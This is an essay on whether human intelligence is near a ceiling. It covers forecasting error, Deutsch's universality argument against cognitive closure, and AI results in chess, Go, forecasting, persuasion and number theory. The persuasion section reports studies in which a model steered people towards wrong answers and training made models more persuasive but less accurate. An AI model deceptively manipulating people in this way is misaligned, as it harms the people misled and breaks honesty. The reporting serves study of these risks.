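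The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, makes the idea exact. It is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Its expected value splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p - x)^2\right] = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability, $q$ is the true probability, and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a government has a 70 per cent chance of falling this year. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and gets an expected score of 0.21. Someone who says 80 per cent gets 0.22. A better mind could remove only the difference of 0.01, and the rest is irreducible.

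Narayanan and Kapoor add that the main human weakness is speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. They also compare AI with people who have tools. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate with almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, a difference they attribute to knowledge and technology. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so they do not predict that AI will stop at the human level in everything.

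Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They restated their general thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) and are expanding it into a book for 2027.

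Daniel Reeves makes a similar case about forecasting in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He and his coauthors compared prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with very simple statistical models. The markets were only slightly better at predicting American football, baseball and Hollywood box-office takings. Reeves thinks most forecasts people care about are roughly as hard as predicting next month's weather, because the systems involved are chaotic.

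Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict by using salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Prediction markets improved on that score by only about 0.04 in sport, but professional forecasters improve on it by about 0.13 on questions that are mostly about geopolitics. So geopolitics is much more predictable than sport, though this doesn't show how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

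Alexander tries to estimate how good the best possible forecaster could be from past advances, such as the progress of chess programs since they first beat the world champion. He guesses that if a market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible forecaster would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent. He admits that some of his calculations are rough. He expects Narayanan and Kapoor to be proved wrong, giving a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, but even he does not expect it to predict events with near certainty.

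A more basic difficulty is that $q$ usually depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a cleverer analyst can divide the governments with a 70 per cent chance of falling into two equal groups, one with a 90 per cent chance and the other with a 50 per cent chance. The average irreducible error drops from 0.21 to 0.17, although nothing about the governments has changed. Some error will remain for any forecaster, because chaotic systems magnify differences too small to measure. But when human forecasters stop improving, they can't tell whether they have reached that limit or whether better ideas would reduce the error further.

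Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that many questions in one prominent comparison can be settled from sports databases or climate records, unlike the novel geopolitical problems that decision-makers ask about. Rough equality is what one would expect at this stage whether AI forecasting is about to level off near the human level or continue past it. Reeves thinks a plateau would reveal little about other work, because he sees forecasting as the exception. He compares citing it against superintelligence to pointing out that AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill.

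Persuasion is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that existing tests ask people for little sacrifice, such as stating a belief or giving up a £20 bonus to charity. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. But agreeing with a debater also takes little sacrifice, so the experiment doesn't test their prediction. Irreducible error doesn't fit persuasion well either, because a persuader usually fails when someone resists, and randomness doesn't determine how much of that resistance a cleverer persuader could overcome.

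In other fields, human performance was plainly far from the limit. According to the same post, accuracy in predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold raised it to about 90, and AI systems have proved things mathematicians had spent years on. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions, but each new one makes it harder to believe that exceptions are rare. Counting "people with AI" as the competitor doesn't help much either. Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the computer alone at chess, but since about 2013 the human has added nothing.

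Speed matters even where accuracy has a cap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes a forecast that took an AI system five minutes and cost him $8, while a human team might need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. A start-up founder told Alexander that the founder's system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, partly because it could examine far more bets than a person could. The founder also said he couldn't repeat the result, because the system had already made the easy profits and others were now competing for what was left.

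### What else results depend on

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence. Greater intelligence can get around some of them much more easily than others.

| Limit | Example | What greater intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow experiments | A drug takes five years to show its effect | Choose better drugs to test, or find an early sign of success |
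| Missing data | Two theories differ only at energies no accelerator reaches | Design new instruments, or find a test in old data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors ruin a long-range weather forecast | Predict averages instead of details |
| Human constraints | Laws, safety rules and habits delay a new technology | Find a version that people will accept |
| Physical law | No signal travels faster than light | Work within the limit |

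If a research project takes ten years, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would shorten it only to five. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because their makers had to learn on real roads without killing people.

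Better thinking can save more time than faster thinking. If a team tests ten drugs one after another and the tenth works, a wiser team might have tested that one first and avoided nine experiments, even if each experiment took just as long. Amodei expects AI to bring enormous progress in biology and medicine, partly because limits that are firm at first can loosen as researchers invent better methods. His list explains why results might arrive slowly. Of the five limits, only intrinsic complexity and physical law are permanent, and neither implies that humans are near the limit of what any mind could achieve.

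### Near on which scale?

The claim that humans are near a limit on intelligence assumes a way to measure how far away the limit is. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence in general has no such measure. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and any way of sorting them into types and weighting each type is arbitrary. For any formula that gives a mind a score of 3.56, they argue, another formula that is about as plausible gives a very different score.

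Saying that humans are "near" the maximum intelligence has no meaning until someone chooses how much each ability counts. Suppose a mind scores 9 out of 10 for understanding other people and 1 out of 10 for arithmetic. Its overall score is 8.2 if understanding people makes up 90 per cent of the total, but 1.8 if arithmetic does. The same objection applies to the claim that humans are far below the maximum, and to Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein.

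The objection is much weaker against claims about particular tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a single scale of intelligence, but they can consistently say that people are near the limit in forecasting elections, because the Brier score measures forecast accuracy. With Chollet's ratio, "near" also has a meaning once someone has fixed the range of tasks and their weights, but it doesn't mean near the limit of intelligence as such.

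Defenders of a single scale reply that abilities tend to go together. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls intelligence too multifaceted for one number, but notes that supporters of IQ scores cite their practical and predictive value. *AI is not normal technology* argues that minds can be ranked even if intelligence has many dimensions, since a person is obviously smarter than a mouse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that a correlation found in one species needn't hold in others. For instance, language models can beat the average person on IQ tests without having the other abilities that the same score would suggest in a human.

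If one mind is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher no matter how much weight each task gets. A mind could therefore be superior to humans in every way even if "twice as intelligent" means nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a mind is much less likely than one that far exceeds people in some ways and falls short in others, because AI's design is so different from the brain's. Reeves replies that AI's current mix of strengths and weaknesses doesn't mean it "won't eventually crush us at everything".

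## Whether some truths are closed to human minds but open to others

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people could, given enough time, understand anything that any other mind could, even one that outperformed them at every task. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suspects otherwise, and has suggested that there may be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains", just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Philosophers use the term cognitive closure for a mind's permanent inability to form the concepts that some truth requires.

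Deutsch answers Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. He argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a greater mind could surpass ours only in speed or memory.

### The argument from universality

A computer is universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A laptop is universal, so it can compute anything a supercomputer can, only more slowly. Deutsch applies universality to brains in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has five steps.

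1. A mind is something that a physical system does, and a universal computer can reproduce what any physical system does.
2. The human brain is universal.
3. So no other mind can run a program that a human brain can't, unless the brain lacks the speed or the memory.
4. People can add speed and memory, because whatever technology makes another mind faster or larger could do the same for theirs.
5. Having a concept takes nothing except the right program. So a person with enough added speed and memory could grasp any concept that another mind can.

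To support step 5, Deutsch imagines someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that calculated which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and the person could then feel love. He thinks a device could likewise replace any special organ for mathematical insight.

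Step 1 depends on what the laws of physics are, so mathematics alone can't prove it. It also doesn't imply that every question can be answered, since some are undecidable, meaning no computer has a general method for answering them.

Step 2 is easier to check. The mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a strip of paper by following a table of rules, such as "in state 3, if the square contains a 1, erase it, move left and go to state 5". With a suitable table, the machine is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, and a person with a pencil can do the same by following that table. One participant in the online discussion objects that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which people don't have. But laptops don't have it either, and a person who runs out of paper can get more.

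Patel doubts step 4 because he doesn't think anyone can easily expand a brain's speed and memory. Since notebooks don't enlarge working memory, Deutsch's argument requires hardware that becomes part of a person's own thinking. Such hardware may be possible, but until someone builds it, Deutsch's conclusion is about what people could become.

### Following rules and understanding

The largest gap in the argument is that someone can run a program without understanding what it computes. Suppose a schoolgirl has a rule book that contains every step of a theorem-proving program. After following the rules for years, she writes out a correct proof of a theorem in advanced geometry. But she can't say what the theorem means, find a mistake in a similar proof or use the idea anywhere else. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese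 follows rules for arranging Chinese characters and produces sensible replies.

The girl still doesn't understand the theorem, though she, the book and the paper together may. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A commenter in the discussion points out that Einstein could take the important results back into his head and reason further with them. The girl can't do this because the symbols mean nothing to her.

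Deutsch could reply that the program should run in her brain and not on her desk. He tells Patel that even an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, in effect transferring the program from a human mind. But if a mind "can" understand whatever it would understand after such rewiring, then chimpanzees can understand quantum theory. So on Deutsch's account, the important difference between people and chimpanzees must be in their software. He thinks human software can reach every explanation, but Turing's result doesn't establish this because it is about machines. A universal laptop with only a calculator program can't play chess unless someone installs another program.

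People can't rely on writing out every possible text and checking each one to find explanations they couldn't otherwise reach. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10<sup>1,477</sup> texts of 1,000 characters, far too many for any physical mind to read. Even a reader with unlimited time would have to recognise the right text, and might fail to if it used concepts the reader couldn't form.

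Patel also asks whether all people are universal explainers. He cites a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says they could learn quantum computing, except for those whose brains are damaged. He attributes their difficulty to culture and interest, and compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel replies that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that brains differ from birth. Deutsch suspects that some unmeasured feature of the twins' upbringing could explain this.

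The twin studies don't refute universality, even if Patel is right about them. People could inherit differences in speed and memory and still be able to learn the same things eventually. A more serious problem for Deutsch would be a healthy, motivated adult who never learned something despite excellent teaching and unlimited time. In practice, Deutsch could always blame the teaching or the motivation, so such failures are hard to count against his view.

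### Rats, monkeys and people

Deutsch's second argument doesn't depend on computers. He thinks that if we believe there are things we couldn't understand even with extra speed and memory, we believe that the world is not explicable. He calls this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn showed how a truth could be closed to one mind without being supernatural. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are natural. He also imagined a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought ours were. Such a mind could never think of atoms, so it might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it would never understand the reason.

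This reply doesn't refute all of Deutsch's argument. He thinks anyone who calls something impossible should explain why, because otherwise they could call anything impossible. The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks biology explains why some questions are beyond human minds. He distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't.

Chomsky's favourite example is a maze in which a rat must turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* he says that no amount of training will teach them this one, because they have no concept of a prime number. A rat might memorise the first few turns, but it wouldn't know what to do at later junctions. Chomsky sees no reason why people should be free of such limits.

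Chomsky gives a more general argument in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014). The genes that let us grow arms and legs also stop us from growing wings. In the same way, he thinks, whatever lets the human mind develop some kinds of understanding must exclude others. He calls this a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology.

A definite structure doesn't guarantee that a mind has blind spots another mind could avoid. A universal computer is a counterexample. Its processor has a fixed design, just as an animal's body does, yet it can carry out every computation that any other computer can. It has limits, but all other computers share them. Evolution may not have given people the mental equivalent of a universal machine, however. The rat shows that some animals do have such blind spots, but there may be a threshold above which the blind spots disappear.

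McGinn thinks human minds can't grasp how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences. Looking inward shows us the experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and he doesn't think studying the brain will reveal the link either. He also argues that a theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation would have to tell us what that experience is like. He thinks we can't form a concept of that experience, just as someone blind from birth can't form the concept of seeing red.

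The bat argument is open to doubt. A theory might specify exactly which activity in a bat's brain produces which experience without giving its readers the experience. Whether that would be a complete explanation depends on what people expect from understanding. McGinn's critics challenge him on the same point.

### Minds with notebooks, instruments and colleagues

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), the fullest reply to McGinn and Chomsky, distinguishes two failures that are easy to confuse. People might be unable to produce an accurate theory of some part of the world, or they might have the theory but be unable to picture what it describes.

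The tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, illustrates the difference. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, and can work out how it would look projected into three dimensions, but nobody can picture one as easily as a cube. Quantum mechanics is similar. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions but find it hard to make sense of. McGinn describes how confused people feel about consciousness. Boudry and colleagues answer that this confusion is evidence only of a failure to picture something, and doesn't show that no one will find the theory.

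To Galileo and his successors, understanding nature meant seeing it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Isaac Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself found absurd. Chomsky argues that scientists then quietly stopped seeking an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories, and he thinks giving up the machine picture was a significant loss. People understand gravity far better than before Newton if understanding means having a clear and accurate theory, but they may have run into a mystery more than three centuries ago if it means seeing how the world works in the way Galileo wanted.

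Intuition can improve, however. Boudry and colleagues note that the moving Earth and the mostly empty atom once seemed as strange as quantum mechanics does now. Experts in quantum mechanics often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. They develop this intuition partly through metaphors, and one metaphor can build on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Newton had explained the solar system by comparing an orbiting planet to a cannonball fired from a mountain.

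Boudry and colleagues also object that people who discuss closure usually have a single unaided brain in mind. People can't see ultraviolet light, but their instruments can detect it. Nobody can model the climate in their head, but teams of scientists can do it with mathematics and computers. Physicists used an enormous accelerator to discover a particle called the Higgs boson. Probably no individual understands every detail of that discovery, but the physicists involved understand it collectively.

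Boudry and colleagues' best example is of alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens conclude that humans, having evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects, will never understand curved space-time or quantum states. They would have been wrong, because people now understand both with nearly the same biology. People invented notation that let them think about things their ancestors couldn't, but a notebook wouldn't do the same for a rat. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, while human thought is more like a universal computer that people can extend indefinitely.

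This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only what people managed to understand, and any truths closed to us would be missing from it. The anthropologists' mistake shows that one plausible argument for closure fails. That should make us suspicious of other such arguments, but it doesn't show that they all fail.

Boudry and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that anyone who names a particular mystery as beyond us must show that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would help. To show that, McGinn would need to know a lot about consciousness, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can understand it. The demand is fair for McGinn but too strong for Rees, who only suggests that there may be something beyond us.

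If human understanding has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to resemble a swamp more than a wall. Each advance would take more people, money and time than the last, but none would be impossible. Deutsch and his critics could both accept that picture, but they would disagree about whether a difficulty that nobody ever overcomes counts as a limit.

### What nobody can imagine

The puzzled mind McGinn describes at least knows that it is missing something. The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, considers truths that people can't even ask about. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't answer questions about physics and has no concept of a question. People may lack something equally basic without being aware of it.

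Wolpert calls human language "horribly limited" and suspects that mathematics shares its limits, because every statement and proof is a finite string of symbols. It would be a lucky coincidence if such strings could express everything about reality. If people could not conceive of what the strings leave out, the strings would still seem to them to express everything.

Mathematicians can prove that no language of finite strings can describe every set of whole numbers. We can list every possible description of such a set, with shorter ones first, and then form a new set that includes 1 exactly when the first set on the list doesn't contain 1, includes 2 exactly when the second doesn't contain 2, and so on. The new set differs from every set on the list in at least one place, so it has no description on the list. In fact, whatever the language, most sets of whole numbers have no description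 in it.

But a computer the size of a galaxy would also use finite strings, so this limit applies to it too. To escape the limit, a mind would need to handle an infinite amount of information at once, and no universal computer could reproduce such a mind. Wolpert's worry is therefore mainly a reason to doubt the first step of Deutsch's argument, the assumption that universal computers can reproduce everything in nature. If that assumption is true, other minds may still have concepts that we lack, but they would also be limited to finite strings.

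### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers had much the same argument in public. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general to us. He gave chess as an example, saying people are bad at it because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play.

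Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he described brains and today's large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines", whose design lets them learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed by people's invention of chess than by how well they play it.

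In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and three colleagues answered that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since a program that plays far better isn't particularly difficult to write. They doubt that brains are even approximately universal, and write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots." They add that even if brains are universal, it doesn't matter much, because people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

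A physical mind can store only a tiny fraction of all possible rules, but that doesn't show that some truths are closed to humans and open to other minds. A rule that gives a yes or no answer to every combination of ten yes-or-no facts needs a table with 1,024 rows. There are 2<sup>1,024</sup> such tables, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. No physical mind could store them all, yet a person could use any one of them by looking up the right row. With 300 facts, the full table would need about 10<sup>90</sup> rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most such rules can't be described much more briefly. Those rules are closed to every physical mind, not just to human ones.

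Chess isn't a blind spot in Chomsky's sense either. A chess champion can often follow a program's winning line afterwards, and a beginner with a pencil could in principle carry out all of the program's calculations, though much more slowly. LeCun explains why people are bad at chess only by their speed and memory, the two differences that Deutsch and Hassabis already allow.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a better case about learning. They propose measuring an AI system by how quickly it picks up new skills, because nobody could test every possible skill. By that measure, taking ten million years to learn a skill is a very poor result. Hassabis and LeCun could agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether to call the brain general.

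### When understanding takes too long

A processor can do a billion steps of a computation in one second. A person who did one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to reproduce that second of work and about 114,000 years to reproduce an hour of it. An explanation could also be too long for a person to follow. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would need over seven million years to read an explanation of a quadrillion words, and would forget the beginning long before reaching the end.

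Deutsch distinguishes lack of time from lack of ability, and says the idea of a universal computer makes sense only if we keep them apart. He also distinguishes knowing a law from working out its consequences. He argues that if the laws of physics included a function nobody could compute, people could still write it down and study its properties. They would still understand the law, even though they couldn't make some predictions from it.

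The distinction is clear, but it is little help to someone who needs the answer. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them solve problems at all. A civilisation that needs a thousand years to work out how to deflect an asteroid will never do so if the asteroid arrives in a hundred. Deutsch has elsewhere used "universality" in a stricter sense, for computers that can do their work without impracticably large resources. A person with a pencil is not universal in that sense, although a person with a good enough computer might be.

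Much of the disagreement depends on what someone means by saying that a mind "can" understand something.

| What "can understand" means | A chimpanzee and quantum theory | A person and a theory known only to a greater mind |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, within a lifetime | No | No, if the theory is long enough |
| With notes, instruments, colleagues and any amount of time | No | Disputed |
| After someone rebuilds the brain | Yes, according to Deutsch | Yes, according to Deutsch |

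Only the middle row contains a real disagreement about human minds as they are. The top row matters more for most practical purposes, and Rees is probably right about it, because some true explanations may be too long for a person to follow in a lifetime.

Deutsch tells Patel that no experiment could prove his view wrong, because it is a philosophical theory. Experiments could still make it more or less believable. Suppose an AI system had a theory that made excellent predictions and could teach it to other AI systems. Researchers could ask it to teach people too, then give those people new problems to solve without its help, to test whether they understood the theory or were only following rules. If people took longer to learn longer theories but always learned them eventually, that would support Deutsch. If people readily learned one theory of a hundred pages, but nobody ever learned another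 that was equally long and needed no more background, that would be good evidence of a blind spot in human understanding, because length could not explain the failure. The evidence would be stronger if an AI system with no more speed or memory than a person had learned both.

Machines might also help with Wolpert's problem, as he considers asking our AI successors what we have missed. People won't discover a truth they can't conceive of, but they could notice that a machine kept succeeding for reasons it couldn't explain to them. They would then have to work out whether the machine was explaining badly or the reasons were beyond them. Repeated success at explaining would be evidence against human blind spots but wouldn't rule them out, because the machine might have blind spots too.

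## How far machines have passed people in games, forecasting and mathematics

When a machine beats the best people at a task, its lead is a lower bound on how far their performance can be exceeded, since a better machine might lead by more. Games give the most precise measurements of this lead, and forecasting gives noisier ones. Mathematics has no score, so the evidence there is problems that machines solved after people had failed.

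### Solved games

A game is solved once someone has worked out the result of perfect play. In noughts and crosses that result is a draw, which any careful adult can achieve, so machines cannot surpass humans at it. Draughts has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. After many years of computation, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play in draughts also leads to a draw.

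The best human checkers player had already come very close to perfection. Marion Tinsley, the long-time world champion, lost seven games in 45 years. Two of those losses were to Schaeffer's program Chinook in a 1992 match, in which Tinsley won four games and drew 33. So a game can be far too large for any person to search and still leave almost no room to play better than a human champion. People who think humans are near a limit believe the same about many other tasks.

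### Chess and Go

The best chess engines are now far stronger than any person. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached, while the engine Stockfish is rated about 3,650 on lists that volunteers compile from games between engines. The two scales don't match exactly, because engines rarely play rated games against people. Taken at face value, the gap means that Carlsen at his best would draw about two games in 85 and lose the rest. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2.5 to 1.5, even though it started each game with a handicap such as a missing pawn.

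*Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, a post on the novelist Hugh Howey's blog, points out that the top chess engines' ratings began to rise more slowly somewhere above 3,500, and suggests that intelligence in general may level off in the same way. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan used the way players' average error shrinks as their ratings rise to estimate that perfect play would rate roughly 3,600. On that estimate, the top engines would have almost no room to improve.

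But a chess rating would level off near perfect play even if the engines' skill kept improving, because of draws. Most experts think that perfect chess is a draw. If they are right, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who avoids losing mistakes. The Elo formula turns results into a rating gap:

$$\text{gap} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the stronger player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The table applies it to an engine that plays a perfect opponent and never wins.

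| Games the engine draws | Perfect player's average score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 191 points |
| 90% | 0.55 | 35 points |
| 98% | 0.51 | 7 points |

An engine that cuts its losses from one game in ten to one in fifty gains only 28 rating points. Organisers of engine tournaments address this by starting games from unbalanced positions, where one side has a real chance of winning. Even perfect play has no single rating, because one perfect player might steer for simple positions that are easy to draw, while another might set traps and win more often.

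Go almost never ends in a draw, because the second player's compensation includes half a point. Its ratings have therefore spread much further. DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero, a year later, at 5,185. On that scale, AlphaGo Zero would be about a 4,000 to 1 favorite to beat the older program.

Handicaps are a more intuitive measure. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and top professionals now need about two against the best programs. Even two may not be enough, since Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art with that handicap in 2018. Before such programs existed, professionals guessed that a perfect player could give them about three stones. If they were right, machines have closed most of the gap between top professionals and perfect play.

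That guess could be much too low, since the programs still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for flaws. It works because the leading program fails to detect that a ring of its stones is about to be captured.

Go also shows why a machine's ability to outplay people tells us little about how efficiently it learns. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair because humans start with more built-in knowledge, but these results don't contradict Chollet's view that people learn about as efficiently as anything could.

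### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the same questions. Its score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{lead} = 100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{professionals}}}{p_{\text{bots}}}$$

averaged over all the questions. A lead of 20 points means that where the bots gave the true outcome 50 per cent, the professionals typically gave it about 61.

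| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | Close to zero |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Ben Wilson reports the last figure in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) and calls it a statistical tie. A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to forecasting 50.13 per cent instead of 50. The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first four seasons, then closed nearly the whole gap within a year.

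AI systems also took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it, according to the AFP report *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the previous cup, people came first and second, and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cautions that luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions.

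The leading systems are much better than an ordinary language model with access to the news. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that entries of this simpler kind ranked 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54 in three cups, among people who answered most of the questions. Specialist developers have evidently made large improvements without waiting for a better underlying model, and there may be more to find.

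A tie could mean that AI forecasting is levelling off near the human level or that it is still improving and will pass it, and small samples make it hard to tell which. In the second quarter of 2025, the 95 per cent margin of error was about plus or minus 8.6 points. If the summer 2026 comparison was similarly precise, either team could really be several points better than the other. The bots had come within the margin of error once before, at the end of 2024, but the professionals then widened their lead.

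Two teams can also tie because they rely on the same information. On ForecastBench, another comparison of people and AI, forecasters see the current prediction market price for some of the questions. *The copier line* calculates how well someone would do by copying that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than copying would have, and none of the others did better by enough to rule out luck. If forecasters all start from the same price and add little to it, they will get similar scores, even if a better mind could have added much more.

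We could learn more by averaging the two teams' forecasts. If both teams miss the best possible forecast by similar amounts and their mistakes are unrelated, averaging would halve the avoidable part of their Brier score, which would prove that neither team had reached the limit. If averaging didn't help, both teams might be at the limit, or they might be making the same mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. Their prediction has held so far, but it looks much less safe than it did in mid-2025. A few more years should settle it. If the bots keep getting more computing power and better methods and still can't outperform trained people, the most likely explanation will be irreducible error.

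### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a similar claim in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People earned money for answering quiz questions correctly, while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. The model succeeded more often than the human persuaders, whether it was steering people towards right answers or wrong ones, and the people it misled earned less.

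Losing a few quiz answers matters little, and the human persuaders were not professionals, so the prediction could still hold when more is at stake. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on whether models are near a limit. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive about political issues, so they had been well short of any ceiling before it. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

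### Short proofs that people had missed

In mathematics, AI went from helping with minor problems to solving some of the most famous ones within a year. We learn the most about people from the shortest proofs, because the length of a nine-page argument can't explain why people failed to find it.

The best-documented case concerns Landau–Siegel zeros. Number theorists often sort primes into two classes. One rule puts primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, such as 5 and 13, in a "plus" class, and those one less, such as 3 and 7, in a "minus" class. Each class should get about half the primes. A Landau–Siegel zero is a solution to a certain equation. If one existed for some rule, nearly all primes up to a very large size would fall in the minus class. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, calls whether they exist "one of the central problems of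 analytic number theory". Researchers were already struggling with a closely related problem in 1934, and Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, mentions many failed attempts to rule the zeros out.

An OpenAI model ruled them out in a manuscript dated 1 October 2026. Leaving out the details, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that such a zero exists. Then almost all primes up to some large size are in the minus class for some rule, and that rule has a whole number $d$ attached to it.
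2. Take numbers of the form $a + b\sqrt{d}$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. If $p$ is an odd minus prime, then raising such a number to the power $p$ leaves the same remainder on division by $p$ as changing the sign of $\sqrt{d}$. For example, 3 is a minus prime for $d = 2$. The cube of $1 + \sqrt{2}$ is $7 + 5\sqrt{2}$, which differs from $1 - \sqrt{2}$ by $6 + 6\sqrt{2}$, a multiple of 3.
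3. Combine a great many of these numbers into one whole number that isn't zero. Because of step 2, each minus prime divides it many times over.
4. A whole number with that many factors must be enormous. But a direct estimate shows that it is smaller than that, so the zero can't exist.

Banks describes the proof as "quite short" and says its method was already familiar from another branch of number theory. By 11 October he had written out and checked every line. Kerr (2026), in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, says OpenAI's manuscript is nine pages long, and his own version needs only five or six. Apart from the OpenAI proof, the newest result he relies on dates from 1981. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Guo, 2026) does not use complex analysis, a standard tool of the field.

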